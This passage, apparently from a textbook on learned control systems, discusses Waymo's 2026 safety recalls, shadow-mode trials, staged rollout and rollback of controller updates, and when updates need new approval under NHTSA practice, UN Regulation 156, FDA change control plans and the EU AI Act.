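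Rollback would probably not have helped with the flooding or construction faults, because the recalls cover software from the previous four years. It might have stopped the school-bus behaviour, which first appeared in the August release, but it would also have removed any improvements in that release. Limiting where a controller operates can be faster than rollback or a new release. The warehouse's operators could likewise let the thermostat rule run the valve whenever the outdoor temperature is above 35 degrees, until engineers fix the student's fault on hot days.

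In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing a fix in June.

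Closed-lane incidents continued in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. These records don't show whether the June fix failed or the cars met situations it did not cover, but the release checks did not prevent the problem from recurring.

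### Silent trials, staged release and rollback

An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it control gradually. The operator first runs the update in shadow mode, where it computes actions that are not carried out. This can reveal crashes, slow calculations, incompatible sensor readings and unexpected differences from the deployed policy's actions.

However, a silent trial can't show what the candidate's actions would have caused. In an earlier example, the warehouse student reacted wrongly to warm air, and its temperature errors grew by 10% a minute. In a silent trial, the deployed policy would keep the air steady, so the candidate would rarely encounter the states in which it fails. Its valve openings could stay within 2 percentage points of the teacher's throughout the trial.

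Operators then release the candidate to a small share of machines and keep the old version on the rest for comparison in the same weather and season. They should choose the first machines at random or match them carefully to the rest, because a test in mild places could miss a fault that appears in hot ones. Favarò and colleagues describe a phased rollout at Waymo with extra monitoring, a cap on the fleet's total mileage, and a separate allocation for each city. Waymo's approval therefore covers how to release a version as well as whether to release it.

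A small release can easily miss a rare fault, as the school-bus figures show. Twelve citations among 3,067 vehicles over 51 days is roughly one per 13,000 vehicle-days, if the whole fleet was running the faulty software. At that rate, a two-week release to 100 cars would have a 10% chance of producing at least one citation. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 39,000 vehicle-days, or 1,000 cars for 39 days. Citations understate the number of incidents, so a critic that searched the logs for every pass of a stopped school bus could detect the fault sooner.

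A company with one warehouse can't release an update to 5% of its sites, but it can start by using the candidate to run the valve on cool nights, with the fallback ready, and add warmer periods later. Success at night would be weak evidence about hot afternoons, so the engineers should treat each extension as a new test.

To prepare for a rollback, operators must keep the old network and the software, sensor settings and maps it used, and practise restoring them. The old version may lack approval for newer tasks. If an update allowed cars to use freeways, for example, restoring the previous version would mean stopping freeway trips.

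### When an update needs a new approval

US federal law doesn't require carmakers to get approval before they change driving software. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with safety standards, and NHTSA can order or investigate recalls when it finds a defect. The regulator may learn about an update only after it has been installed. In the school-bus case, NHTSA e-mailed Waymo on 24 November 2025 to ask whether it had made a fix, a week after the company had finished installing one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). State permits can add stricter controls, as California's freeway ban did.

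UN Regulation No. 156 applies in countries that have adopted it, including those in the EU, but not in the United States. It requires vehicle manufacturers to have an approved system for managing updates, with records of which software each vehicle type uses and checks on whether an update is safe and compatible. If an update affects a feature covered by the vehicle's type approval, such as its braking, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. Retraining a network that controls such a feature could therefore need approval even if the network's structure stays the same.

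US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, in which it describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, updates that follow it need no new application. The manufacturer must apply again if an update falls outside the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it gives the device a major new use. A plan for monthly retraining would need to specify the data, the tests and the limits on performance. The manufacturer couldn't use the plan to release a retrained controller that failed one of those tests.

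The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Under Recital 128, these modifications include changes to the system's software architecture or purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

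This exemption applies less clearly to a student that stays fixed until engineers replace it. The recital describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, which fits a controller that learns live better than one with monthly releases. But the act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee, so a planned replacement could still avoid a new assessment. If the warehouse were subject to these rules, its engineers could specify the student's structure, data sources and gate in advance. A new student would then probably need another assessment only if it departed from that specification, for example by also controlling the fans.

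Article 15 of the act also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The earlier example of the shrinking valve opening shows the broader problem of a controller shaping its own training data.

The EU postponed these high-risk requirements in July 2026, and they don't apply yet. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses that the act lists as high-risk. These include some systems in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also moves machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law instead.

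Many controllers will fall outside the high-risk rules. The act's infrastructure category covers safety components in areas such as electricity, heating, water and critical digital infrastructure. A controller that protects a data centre from overheating might qualify, but the food warehouse's valve probably would not. Even where the rules apply to infrastructure, providers generally do the conformity assessment themselves, so a new approval might not involve an outside inspector.

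Most high-risk systems already in service when the rules take effect will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private operator that retrains the same network structure every month may be able to argue that its design has not changed significantly, even if none of the original weights remain.
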